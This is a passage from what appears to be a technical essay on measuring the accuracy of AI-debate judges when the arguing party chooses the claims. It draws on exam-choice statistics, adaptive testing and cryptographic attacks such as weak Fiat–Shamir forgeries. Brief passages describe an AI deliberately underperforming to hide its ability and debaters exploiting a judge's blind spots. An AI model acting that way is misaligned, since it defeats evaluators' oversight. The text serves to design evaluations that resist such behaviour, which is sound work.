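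Pena and colleagues compared two patterns of choice that were more natural, using simulations in which 1,000 students each chose 20 of 50 items. When students were ten times as likely to pick an item below their ability level as one above it, the Rasch model worked fairly well, and most of its 95% intervals contained the true difficulties. When students were instead ten times as likely to pick an item they would answer correctly as one they would get wrong, none of the 50 intervals contained the true difficulty in the example the paper shows.

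### Corrections for choice

Statisticians have tried to correct the scores afterwards. In *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, Wang, Jin and colleagues add a second number for each student to represent how much that student benefits from choosing. The model worked well on data simulated to fit it. Pena and colleagues report that its developers do not consider it valid when students' choices break the two conditions in the ways Bradlow and Thomas described.

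Another approach models the probability of every possible combination of items. That is manageable when students choose three problems out of five, but there are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 items out of 50. By the usual rule of ten students per estimated quantity, the exam would need more than 900 trillion students.

Pena and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from students' choices. They count how often students choose each pair of items together, calculate from these counts how central each item is, and use that as a first estimate of how easy it is. When students picked items they would answer correctly, the estimated difficulties were still all too low by a similar amount. To correct this, the team made two items compulsory, compared their estimated difficulties with and without choice, and added the difference to the estimates for all 50 items. In the most extreme case, where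 students were 30 times as likely to choose items they would get right, the typical error was 0.17 units with the new method and 0.24 with the Rasch model. It was 0.12 when students chose at random.

The two compulsory items matter because the chosen answers alone don't show which kind of choice produced them. Culpepper and Balamuta (2017), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, avoid this problem with a design called "answer two, choose one". Examiners have both answers and can study the choice as extra information about the student. However, the design takes twice as much answering time, and saving time was one of the reasons for offering a choice.

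### Tests that pick the next question

In computerised adaptive testing, a program starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the person's ability from the answer, picks the next item to suit that estimate, and repeats this until the estimate is precise enough. Under the Rasch model, the statistical information an item gives about ability is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the person answers correctly. This is 0.25 when the item's difficulty equals the person's ability but only about 0.10 when they are two units apart on the model's scale, so a test made up of items that far from the person's ability needs more than twice as many of them for the same precision.

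This selection is far from random, since strong students get hard items and weak students get easy ones. The percentage of right answers is almost useless as a score, because a well-matched test brings everyone close to 50%. A score that takes difficulty into account is still valid, for a reason that follows from the probability of the whole record:

P(answers and items | θ) = product of P(each answer | θ, b) × product of P(each item | earlier answers).

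The second product does not contain θ because the program's only information about the student is the answers already on record. For a given record, the product is therefore the same at every ability, so it cancels when a scorer compares one possible ability with another.

For example, a program starts with an item of difficulty 0 and follows a right answer with an item of difficulty 2. A student gets the first right and the second wrong. The probability of these answers is 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44 for a student of ability 0 and 0.88 × 0.50 = 0.44 for one of ability 2. The probability is highest, at 0.53, for an ability of 1, so the program estimates the student's ability as 1. Everyone who gets the first item right receives the hard item next, so receiving it adds no evidence beyond the first answer, whereas asking for it would have been evidence.

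*Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) applies this test to several causes of missing answers, including time limits, skipped questions and students' choice of questions. *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* (Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn) divides selection into internal, which uses only earlier answers on the same test, and external, which uses other information such as the student's level of education. Internal selection is ignorable as long as the scorer keeps all the answers the program used to select questions.

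Adversarial benchmarks fail on that last point. Their developers also use a model's recorded answers to select questions, but they then drop the correct answers from the record.

External selection needs a different treatment. If a school gives easier papers to students with less education, the type of paper gives information about ability that the answers may not fully reveal, so Jewsbury and colleagues recommend estimating a separate distribution of ability for each group. Doing this in a purely adaptive test is a mistake because it counts the early answers twice, once directly and once through the group they led to. In their simulations, the right method for each design recovered the item difficulties well, while the wrong method exaggerated the differences between groups in the adaptive test and understated them under external selection. Some real tests mix the two kinds of selection.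 PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, routes people by their earlier answers, their education and whether they are native speakers.

Errors in calibration make an adaptive test seem more precise than it is, even when the selection is ignorable. A program that always picks the item that looks most informative will tend to pick items whose value the test makers have overestimated by chance.

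### Adaptive tests of language models

Running a large benchmark on many models is expensive, so researchers have begun to test AI adaptively. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) introduced ATLAS, a system that chooses each item for the information it should provide about the model's ability. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), ATLAS needs substantially fewer items for a similarly precise estimate. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applied adaptive testing to medical knowledge, using simulations and 38 language models. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extended it to tasks with continuous scores instead of right or wrong answers.

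Calibration is harder for models than for students, because there are thousands of benchmark questions but few models to try them on. Even for an item of ideal difficulty, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is about 2/√n, where n is the number of test-takers. This is 0.03 units with 5,000 students but 0.32 with 40 models, enough to change an expected 50% chance of a correct answer to 58%. Models that share training data or a developer also resemble one another, so 40 of them probably provide less information than 40 unrelated people would. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* tries to get more information from each model by using probabilities as well as the usual records of right and wrong answers.

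The Rasch model also assumes that one number describes ability. This assumption can fail for a language model, which may have seen some benchmark questions in training and answer those correctly however hard they are. If an adaptive program asks a few of these questions early, it will overestimate the language model's ability and move on to questions that are too hard. Later answers can correct the estimate, but adaptive tests are used because they are short, which leaves fewer questions for correcting it.

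A model could also influence an adaptive test by deliberately answering questions wrong, which would bring it easier ones. This would not raise its score, because the wrong answers still count, but it could lower the score and so hide the model's ability. The selection of questions would still be ignorable in the statistical sense, although the score would measure the model's behaviour on the test rather than its ability.

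### From students to debaters

In a debate, researchers measure the accuracy of the judge, a person or model, but a debater influences which claim is judged. The Rasch model can describe this too, with θ as the judge's ability and b as the claim's difficulty. The selection is then ignorable if debaters cannot tell which claims the judge would get right and do not choose harder or easier claims depending on the judge's ability. Debaters trained against a particular judge are likely to violate both conditions, since training rewards them for learning what that judge accepts.

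Students choose questions less skillfully than a debater in training can, because they sit an exam only once, while the debater can get feedback from thousands of verdicts. Nearly a third of the history students picked the topic on which they scored lower. The debater may also have a different aim, since students always try to answer correctly, but a debater with a false case is trying to get the judge to reach the wrong verdict.

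The difference in aims matters most when the judge is accurate. Suppose a judge gets 90% of claims right, its errors are independent, and someone who can foresee every verdict chooses one claim from a list.

| Claims on the list | Accuracy if the chooser wants right verdicts | Accuracy if the chooser wants wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 35% |
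| 50 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

A helpful chooser can add at most 10 points, while a hostile one can take away nearly all 90. A chooser about as skilled as the history students, who identifies the better of two claims 70% of the time when the verdicts would differ, moves the figure only to 94% if helpful or 86% if hostile. The exam experiments therefore show that people's choices distort scores, but the size of that distortion is a poor guide to how much a trained opponent could distort them.

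The statistical corrections are even less likely to carry over. Pena and colleagues designed their correction for students who prefer items they can answer, so it treats popular items as easy. If debaters seek out the judge's mistakes, the popular claims will be the hard ones. Two compulsory items were enough in the simulation because choice had shifted all the difficulties by a similar amount. A debater may instead concentrate on a handful of claims, and the judge would then have to rule on many more claims that the debater did not pick.

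Thissen and colleagues considered avoiding the problem by treating the choice as part of the exam. Everyone then takes the same exam, which consists of all the items plus the task of choosing among them, so no adjustment is necessary. Researchers could likewise measure the debaters and the judge as one system, including the debaters' choice of claims. The result would describe that system fairly, but only as long as the debaters kept choosing in the same way.

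## Cryptographic proofs in which the prover picks the statement

Statistical corrections for exam choice depend on assumptions about how people choose. Cryptographers avoid such assumptions by designing proof systems that limit the chance of accepting each false claim separately. But a limit that holds for a claim fixed in advance can fail when the prover picks the claim later. Designers have overlooked this difference in working systems, including one used in real elections.

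### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks random questions. Suppose the prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that two pens have different colours. The verifier puts the pens behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the pens are identical. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

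This protocol has the two properties every proof system needs. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false statement with at most a small, stated probability, whatever the prover does. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, contrasts this with the traditional view of a proof as a fixed text, where false statements have no valid proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, from interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in a feasible amount of time.

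The prover can bring any pair of pens. The verifier flips the coins after the prover has chosen, so every identical pair has the same one-in-a-million chance of passing.

### When the prover sees the random string first

Interaction is impractical when thousands of people need to check the same proof. In a non-interactive proof, the prover sends a single message that anyone can check. A public random string, generated by someone both sides trust, replaces the verifier's random choices, so the prover can read the string before deciding what to prove.

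The lecture notes by Pakala and Bandyopadhyay (2017), in *Non interactive Zero Knowledge*, define soundness for both orders of events. In non-adaptive soundness, the false statement x is fixed before anyone sees the string:

for every false x, Pr[some proof of x passes] ≤ δ.

In adaptive soundness, the prover picks x after seeing the string:

Pr[for some false x, some proof of x passes] ≤ δ.

A string is bad for a false statement x if it lets some proof of x pass. Non-adaptive soundness limits the share of strings that are bad for any one false statement to δ. An adaptive prover succeeds if the string is bad for at least one of N false statements, which has a probability of at most N·δ, the sum of the N separate limits. How close the probability comes to N·δ depends on how much the sets of bad strings overlap. The table uses N = 1,000 and δ = 0.1%.

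| Which strings are bad | Statement fixed first | Prover picks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same strings for every statement | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Independent for each statement | 0.1% | 63% |
| Different strings for each statement | 0.1% | 100% |

As an example of the last row, suppose the string is a random number from 1 to 1,000, and the verifier wrongly accepts statement number k whenever the string is k. A prover committed to statement 17 almost always fails, but one that reads the string before choosing a statement always succeeds.

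Pakala and Bandyopadhyay close the gap by repeating the proof with fresh strings. With three independent strings, the error per statement in the example falls to one in a billion, so the total error across 1,000 statements is at most one in a million. There are up to 2^ℓ statements of ℓ bits, so they repeat the proof until the error per statement is 2^(−2ℓ). The total error is then at most 2^ℓ × 2^(−2ℓ) = 2^(−ℓ).

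The proof gets longer as the statements do, which is a problem for systems meant to produce very short proofs of long computations. Wu's *Adaptively-Sound SNARGs for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* describes constructions from 2024 that keep the proofs short and lengthen the public string instead. These constructions need stronger assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

The definitions also differ on provers that don't know whether their statement is true. Fischlin and Rohrbach, in *Single-to-Multi-Theorem Transformations for Non-Interactive Statistical Zero-Knowledge*, call soundness "exclusive" if it covers only provers that always output false statements. "Penalizing" soundness also covers provers that sometimes output true statements, but doesn't count the true ones as wins. The two definitions are equivalent when the statement comes first (for provers that may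 have stored advice for each input length), but not when the prover picks it later. Fischlin and Rohrbach cite a protocol by Arte and Bellare that meets the exclusive definition but fails the penalizing one. An AI that is unsure whether its claims are true resembles the provers that only the penalizing definition covers.

### Forging a Schnorr proof

Most deployed systems use the Fiat–Shamir transform to avoid interaction. It relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The prover computes the verifier's challenge itself by hashing the messages so far.

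A Schnorr proof is a simple case. The prover wants to show that it knows a secret exponent x for which X = g^x, where g and X are public. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by the prime counts. The interactive version has four steps:

1. The prover picks a random number a and sends the commitment A = g^a.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover sends the response z = a + cx.
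4. The verifier checks that g^z = A·X^c.

A prover that could answer two different challenges for the same A could calculate x by subtracting one response from the other. A prover that doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and succeeds only if the verifier picks it.

In the weak Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge c is a hash of A alone. If the prover is free to choose X, it can leave that choice until last. It fixes A, computes c, picks any z, and solves the verifier's equation:

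X = (g^z / A)^(1/c).

This example uses numbers modulo 23 with g = 2. The powers of 2 repeat after 11 steps, so exponents work modulo 11. Let A = 3, suppose its hash is c = 4, and let z = 5. Then 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9, and 9/3 = 3. Since 4 × 3 = 12 leaves 1 modulo 11, raising to the power 1/4 is the same as cubing, so X = 3^3 = 27, which leaves 4. The verifier calculates 3·4^4 = 768, which leaves 9 and matches 2^5, so the proof passes even though the prover never used x.

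With numbers this small, anyone can see that 4 = 2^2. In the very large groups used in practice, the prover would have a valid-looking proof that it knows an exponent it cannot feasibly find. *How Not to Prove Yourself* (Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi, 2012) shows that a general method for extracting x from such a prover would also solve the discrete logarithm problem of finding x from g^x.

The strong transform hashes X together with A. Suppose the hash of X = 4 and A = 3 is 7. The verifier calculates 3·4^7, which leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 9, and rejects. If the prover solves for a new X, the challenge changes again. The weak version is safe for Schnorr's digital signatures because the signer's public key X is fixed before any forger starts work.

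In this example, X is a power of 2, so the only false claim is that the prover knows the exponent. A related proof by Chaum and Pedersen can fail more seriously. It is meant to show that the same exponent x satisfies both X = g^x and S = R^x. The prover sends two commitments, A and B, and the verifier checks that g^z = A·X^c and R^z = B·S^c. Chaum and Pedersen's hash covers R, S, A and B but not X.

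Suppose the prover chooses R = 8, S = 18, A = 2 and B = 4, again modulo 23, and the hash gives c = 4. Because X was left out of the hash, the prover can still choose it. It solves the second equation to get z = 5, and then the first to get X = 2. Both checks pass, since 2^5 and 2·2^4 both equal 9, while 8^5 and 4·18^4 both equal 16. But X = 2^1 and S = 8^2, so the exponents differ and the statement is false.

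### Helios and later cases

Helios is an online voting system in which voters and election officials publish proofs that they followed the rules. The International Association for Cryptologic Research has used it to elect its board, and the Belgian university UCLouvain has used it to elect its president. All of Helios's proofs used the weak transform, and Bernhard and colleagues found attacks that worked on the version then online.

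In the most realistic attack, corrupt officials collude with one voter. For each candidate, a normal ballot contains an encrypted number and a proof that the number is 0 or 1. The officials choose the commitments first, compute the hash, and then solve for an election key and an encrypted vote that make the proof pass. The ballot can then add or remove any number of votes for a candidate, and nobody can distinguish its proof from a normal one.

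The officials can do this for only one ballot per election, because the key has to fit the hash of that ballot's proof. One ballot could still decide an election in which people can approve any number of candidates. In the UCLouvain election and the 2010 IACR election, voters could select only a limited number of candidates, and Bernhard and colleagues calculate that the attack could not have changed either result. In a more demanding attack, officials who also obtained the random numbers used to encrypt all the votes could announce any outcome.

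They proposed hashing the whole statement and rejecting repeated encrypted votes. They proved that, with these changes, Helios keeps ballots secret if a standard problem is hard and the hash function behaves like a perfectly random function, an idealization called the random oracle model.

In *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found the same mistake, known as weak Fiat–Shamir, 36 times across 12 proof systems. As in the Schnorr attack, the attacker finds a public value that the hash leaves out, fills in the rest of the proof freely, and solves for that value. In Plonk, a popular system for proving that a computation is correct, the attacker can choose all but one of the public values and find the last by solving one linear equation.

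Two of the vulnerable systems were blockchains, where the flaw let an attacker create unlimited money. On the Dusk network, an attacker could create a coin worth a trillion units and then adjust another public number in the transaction until the forged proof passed. Dusk's developers received the warning on 18 March 2022, four days before their test network launched, and deployed a fix on 11 April. No user funds were at risk. Incognito Chain had been running since November 2019. Its developers learned of the flaw in April 2023 and fixed it within a week. Forged proofs look exactly like honest ones, so in Dusk's case Dao and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had used the attack.

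Dao and colleagues partly blame academic papers, which often mention the transform without specifying what to hash. The paper that introduced Bulletproofs, another widely used system, described the transform incorrectly until 2022. Dao and colleagues also built a tool, Decree, which reports an error if a programmer leaves a required value out of the hash.

### The 2025 attack on a standard proof system

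Hashing the whole statement does not always help. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack by the prover on a system that uses the strong transform. The system is based on the Goldwasser-Kalai-Rothblum (GKR) protocol. A prover uses it to show that a circuit, a computation made up of additions and multiplications, gives a certain output for some secret input. The prover chooses the circuit, and the verifier keeps a short fingerprint of it.

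When the output is two numbers, the verifier draws the line whose height is the first number at 0 and the second at 1. The verifier then tests the claimed output at one random point r. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a false claim is very unlikely to pass if r comes from a huge range. In the non-interactive version, r is a hash of the circuit's fingerprint, the claimed output and a commitment to the secret input.

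The attacker builds a circuit that calculates this hash itself:

1. It takes a secret input w and treats it as the fingerprint of a circuit.
2. It computes the commitment to w, and then γ, the hash of w, the claimed output (0, 0) and that commitment.
3. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ, so the circuit can never output (0, 0). The prover claims that it does, and uses the circuit's fingerprint as w. The hash inside the circuit then has the same inputs as the verifier's hash, so γ = r. The true output gives the line γ − t, where t is the position along the line, and the claimed output gives a line that is zero everywhere. The two lines meet only at t = γ, which is the point the verifier checks. If γ is 7, for example, the true output is (7, 6), and its line reaches zero at t = 7. The prover completes the remaining steps honestly, and the verifier accepts every time.

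The GKR-based system was secure in the random oracle model, but a real hash function is a program, so a large enough circuit can run it. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict the hash or find a flaw in it. The attacker supplies the fingerprint as an input because building it into the circuit would change the fingerprint. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked only on protocols designed to fail.

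Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to convert almost any circuit into one that computes the same function but has a hidden back door that lets the prover "prove" any output. A reviewer who tested only what the circuit computes would find nothing wrong. Some versions of the attack work even when the circuit is fixed before anyone chooses the hash function, though these are less practical or need extra assumptions. Very simple circuits with one standard form do not seem to be vulnerable.

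The team notified Polyhedra, whose Expander software uses this kind of system, and the company added protections. The main countermeasure is to prevent the circuit from computing the hash, either by making the hash take more successive steps than the circuit allows or by requiring the prover to commit to intermediate results. The paper leaves open whether systems with such limits are secure.

### Turning a chosen question into random ones

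For some problems, a verifier can make the prover's choice of question almost irrelevant. Suppose f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Let f(x) = 5x modulo 23, and suppose the verifier has a program that computes it correctly for every x except 4. A prover who knows this can ask about 4 every time, so the program is always wrong despite its 96% accuracy on random inputs. The verifier therefore picks a random r from 0 to 22, runs the program on 4 + r and on r, and subtracts the second result from the first, modulo 23. If r is 9, the results are 19 and 22, and 19 − 22 = −3, which is 20 modulo 23, the correct value of f(4). The answer is wrong only if r is 0 or 4, so the error rate falls from 100% to about 9%. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer lowers the error rate further.

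This method is called random self-reduction. Each of the two inputs, on its own, is a random draw from the whole pool, so its selection weight is 1 however the prover chose x. If the program is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the chance of error on any chosen input is at most 2ε. The program's errors must be determined before the verifier picks r. A prover that answered the queries itself could use the wrong function 6x throughout, and every subtraction would give a result consistent with it. The method therefore extends good average accuracy to every input, but someone must first establish the average accuracy.

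The discrete logarithm problem can be randomized in the same way. To find the base-2 exponent of 4 modulo 23, a verifier can multiply 4 by 2^5 to get 13, ask for the exponent of 13, which is 7, and subtract 5 to get 2. Wu uses this in an argument for adaptive soundness. Because nobody knows in advance which false statement a cheating prover will pick, Wu attaches a differently randomized copy of one hard problem to every statement, so that a proof of any false statement would solve the original problem.

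Few everyday claims can be checked this way, because the verifier needs to turn the claim into random members of the pool and then combine their answers into an answer to the original. The verifier can't add a number to the claim that a drug is safe during pregnancy, and knowing the truth about a few random drugs wouldn't settle it. Rewording the claim, or changing the names in a legal question, may remove some effects of style, but it usually doesn't remove whatever made the judge likely to get the claim wrong.

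### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes Self-Proving Models, which are trained to produce an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that it is correct. In an experiment, the researchers trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answer.

Such answers can have short proofs. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, and a prover can point out that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 2 × 12 − 18. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide 2 × 12 − 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier needs only a few arithmetic operations, and no wrong answer can pass.

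Soundness holds for every input and every model, including one trained to cheat, so the verifier accepts no wrong answers however the inputs are selected. The other part of the guarantee, the model's rate of giving a correct answer and proving it, is an average over random inputs, so selection can make the model look better or worse than it is. If the model succeeds on 95% of random inputs, its success rate is zero when someone picks only from the other 5%, and 100% when someone avoids them.

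The drawback is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each type of problem. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, which could extend the approach to tasks where nobody knows how to write one. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have studied when training a prover and a verifier together leads to a valid proof system, and that Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of training made solutions easier to check for people with limited time.

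Easier checking is useful but does not guarantee soundness. A trained verifier's record covers only the provers and problems it was tested on, and a new prover may find errors in the verifier that earlier provers missed. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as a checker in their protocol only if its chance of passing a false claim had an upper bound that held for every prover strategy.

### What human judges can borrow

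A judge's blind spots resemble a random string that the prover has already read. Because they exist before the arguing party picks its claim, a party that has studied the judge can pick a claim that exploits them. Suppose there are 100 judges and 1,000 false claims, and each claim would fool exactly five judges. The average judge is then fooled by 50 claims, and a party that knows who will judge can submit one of those and win every time. If the organisers instead pick the judge at random after the party has committed to a claim, the party wins only 5% of the time, whichever claim it picks.

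This order of events takes little effort, and it works for people as well as programs. The party must commit to everything it controls, including definitions and sources, because it could exploit an open definition in the same way as the number missing from the hash. The assumption that no false claim fools more than five judges in 100 is harder to satisfy. Some misconceptions fool most people, and drawing judges by lot does not help against those.

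Organisers can also use the N·δ calculation to allow for repeated attempts. For the conference schedule with ten requirements, 29 random checks were enough to keep the chance of accepting a single flawed schedule below 5%. If an AI may submit 100 flawed schedules, the organiser has to lower the limit to 0.05% per schedule to keep the total chance of accepting any of them below 5%, and that takes 73 checks. A program can run all 73 without a mistake, but an organiser who does each check correctly 99% of the time could accept only 48% of sound schedules, compared with 75% after 29 checks.

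Breaking an argument into small steps does not make people as reliable as programs either. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

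## How to draw claims from a source the arguing party does not control

Few claims outside mathematics have a sound verifier, so people who rely on a judge usually know only its average accuracy. To know which claims that average applies to, they need to know how the test claims were chosen. In independent claim sourcing, the arguing party controls neither the source of the claims nor the rule for drawing them. Evaluators define the pool, list its claims, have others determine the correct answers, freeze the AI and the judge, and only then draw claims at random.

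### From a decision to a list of claims

The right pool of claims depends on the decision the accuracy figure will inform. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a judge can approve an AI's answers to patients' medication questions without a pharmacist. The pool is then the answers the AI would give to that hospital's patients. Its answers to medical exam questions or to questions from the general public would be different pools. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The site's prompts are closer to real use than a fixed test's, but they reflect the people who visit the site.

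The claims can come from several kinds of source.

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logged user questions | Close to real use | Future users may ask different things |
| Commissioned experts | Can cover rare or dangerous topics | Experts may prefer unusual or difficult questions |
| Existing records, such as audits or lab results | The answers already exist | The AI may have seen them in training |
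| Questions whose answers arrive later | No answers to leak | Questions that resolve quickly may be unusual |

An evaluator who uses logs should draw from all of them, including conversations that nobody rated, because users tend to leave feedback when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed language model whose quality appeared to be 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction. If the hospital wants to know how often patients get a wrong answer, a question that 50 patients ask should count 50 times.

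### Settling the answers and making the draw

The people who determine the true answers should have no stake in the result and should not see the AI's arguments or the judge's verdicts. They can determine the answers for the whole list in advance if existing records contain them. If each answer takes an expert several hours, they can wait until the claims are drawn and work only on those.

Experts' mistakes also affect the measurement. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of claims, independently of the judge's errors, a judge with a true accuracy of 87% will score about 83%. Experts will also fail to settle some claims, and evaluators should keep those in the report. Suppose 10% of the drawn claims remain unsettled and the judge is right on 89% of the rest. Its accuracy on all the drawn claims is then between about 80% and 90%. Dropping the unsettled claims, which are probably among the hardest,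 would hide that range.

Freezing means recording the exact versions of the AI and the judge, and their prompts, and changing nothing until the test is over. For human judges, it means fixing the instructions, the pay and the rules for recruiting them. An AI that kept learning from the verdicts would be a different system by the end of the test.

Before drawing the random sample, which is the last step, evaluators can number the claims, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, and announce that the seed for the draw will be a future public number, such as a lottery result. Anyone with the list can then repeat the draw. Without an agreed seed, an evaluator could try several seeds and publish the sample with the highest accuracy. With samples of 480 claims, the highest of 20 results would typically overstate an accuracy of 87% by about 3 percentage points.

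### How many claims to draw

To estimate an accuracy A within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the number of random claims needed is about

n = 1.96² × A(1 − A) / m².

For the pool of 800 easy and 200 hard claims, A is 0.87, so a margin of error of 3 points requires drawing 483 claims if the same claim can be drawn more than once.

Drawing without replacement takes fewer, because every new verdict covers part of the pool that was still unknown. With N claims in the pool, the number falls to

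n / (1 + (n − 1)/N),

which is 326 when N is 1,000. This assumes that the judge would give the same verdict on a claim every time. If its verdicts vary from run to run and the evaluator wants its long-run accuracy, some noise would remain even after one verdict on every claim, and the number needed is about 435. For a pool of a million claims, drawing without replacement saves almost nothing.

Evaluators do not know the accuracy in advance, so the safe plan is to assume 50%, which requires 1,067 claims drawn with replacement, or to run a small pilot first. They also need more claims if these come in clusters, such as ten from each document, because a judge who misunderstands a document may get several of its claims wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas to account for clustering. If the correlation between errors on claims from the same document is 0.1, drawing ten claims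 per document nearly doubles the number needed, from 483 to about 920.

An evaluator needs a different calculation when the judge makes no errors in the sample. A judge with a true error rate of 1% would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 random claims right. An evaluator who sees no errors in 300 claims can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n claims, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

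The rule applies only to randomly drawn claims, so it gives no limit for the pool if the arguing party picked the 300. The limit on the judge's rate of accepting false claims also depends on how many of the 300 were false. If only 30 were, the 95% limit is about 10%. A low average error rate does not protect against claims picked to fool the judge, so the evaluators also need to know what happens when the arguing party can choose the claims.

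### Adding a choice arm and a search arm

In a second arm of the experiment, the arguing party sees the same list and chooses 200 of the 1,000 claims. The evaluators run this arm twice, rewarding the party in one run for making the judge look accurate and in the other for getting the judge to err. As in the "choose one, answer all" exams, the judge also rules on claims the party did not choose, without knowing which claims those are.

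The comparison works only if the party argues equally well for both groups, so evaluators can have it write all its arguments before asking it to choose.

If the party can tell easy claims from hard ones, the results will be roughly as follows.

| The party's aim | Accuracy on its 200 claims | Accuracy on the other 800 | Effect of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judge look accurate | 95% | 85% | +8 points |
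| Make the judge err | 55% | 95% | −32 points |

The effect is the difference from the pool's 87%. Both rows average to 87%, since 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% and 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 95% both equal 87%. The evaluators can judge a random draw of 435 claims instead of all 800 unchosen ones. The draw will include about 348 unchosen claims and 87 chosen ones, so each run needs only about 113 more verdicts to cover the rest of the chosen claims.

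In a third arm, the party searches for claims that fool the judge, within a budget the evaluators set in advance, such as a number of trial verdicts from a copy of the judge. Suppose the judge's verdicts vary from run to run and the budget is 1,130 trials. The party tries all 1,000 claims once and finds about 130 errors. It tries those again and keeps the 42 or so that fool the copy twice. As with filtered benchmarks, the evaluators then need a fresh run, in which the judge will get about 43% of the remaining claims wrong. If the party had kept all 130 after the first pass, the judge would have got only 33% wrong, because many of those errors happened by chance.

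The budget matters because a search that finds nothing shows only that this party failed with this many trials. Another party might find worse claims with ten times as many.

An AI with a reason to hide its skill could also choose and search badly on purpose, then exploit the judge after deployment. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving the same task and budget to people or to another model, though both may be worse at it.

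### What the reader should get

Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 answers are false, and the judge accepts 60 of them and rejects 70 of the 900 true ones. That makes 130 errors, or 87% accuracy. A report on the evaluation could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the judge may approve answers without a pharmacist |
| Pool | 1,000 answers to logged patient questions, 100 of them false |
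| Random draw | 435 answers, without replacement, from a public seed |
| Answers left unsettled | None |
| Accuracy on the random draw | 87% (84% to 90%) |
| False answers accepted | 60% (45% to 75%) |
| True answers rejected | 8% (5% to 10%) |
| Party chooses 200 to make the judge look accurate | 95% accuracy |
| Party chooses 200 to make the judge err | 55% accuracy |
| Search with 1,130 trial verdicts | 42 answers found; 57% accuracy on a fresh run |

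A hospital that sends every answer to the judge can expect about 87% accuracy. If someone who wants false answers approved can choose which answers to submit, 55% is a better estimate. The hospital should probably reject the plan either way, because the judge accepts most of the false answers.

The interval for false answers is wide because a random draw of 435 contains only about 44 of them. If the experts have already determined which answers on the whole list are true, the evaluators can judge all 100 false answers and a random sample of the true ones. False answers are then overrepresented, but the evaluators know by how much and can correct the overall accuracy exactly. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method, which weights each result by one divided by its chance of selection.

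### When reweighting can replace a random draw

Sometimes the only verdicts available are on claims that the arguing party chose. Evaluators can still sort those claims into groups, such as easy and hard, and weight each group by its share of the pool. Suppose the pool is 80% easy claims and 20% hard ones, but the party chose 100 of each. If the judge was right on 95% of the easy claims and 55% of the hard ones, its unweighted accuracy would be 75%. Weighting the groups gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%, the correct figure for the pool.

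For this to work, the evaluators must know each group's share of the whole pool, the party must have chosen some claims from every group, and its choice within each group must be unrelated to whether the judge errs. The last condition is another case of ignorable selection, which *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) defines relative to recorded traits, such as a claim's difficulty in this case.

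In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), the team had models rewrite test prompts in different people's writing styles and dropped rewrites that failed a check on their meaning. This left different prompts for different styles, so the team sorted the original prompts into ten difficulty groups and reweighted the remaining ones to restore the original mix of difficulty. The reweighting was reasonable because the team had the full original test to compare with and no arguing party had picked the prompts to influence the scores.

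An arguing party that knows the judge well can violate the last condition. In every case in the table below, it chooses 100 easy and 100 hard claims, but in two cases it also selects within each group.

| Choice within each group | Easy claims judged correctly | Hard claims judged correctly | Raw accuracy | Reweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 75% | 87% |
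| Flattering | 99 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 89.5% | 95.2% |
| Hostile | 85 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 57.5% | 74% |

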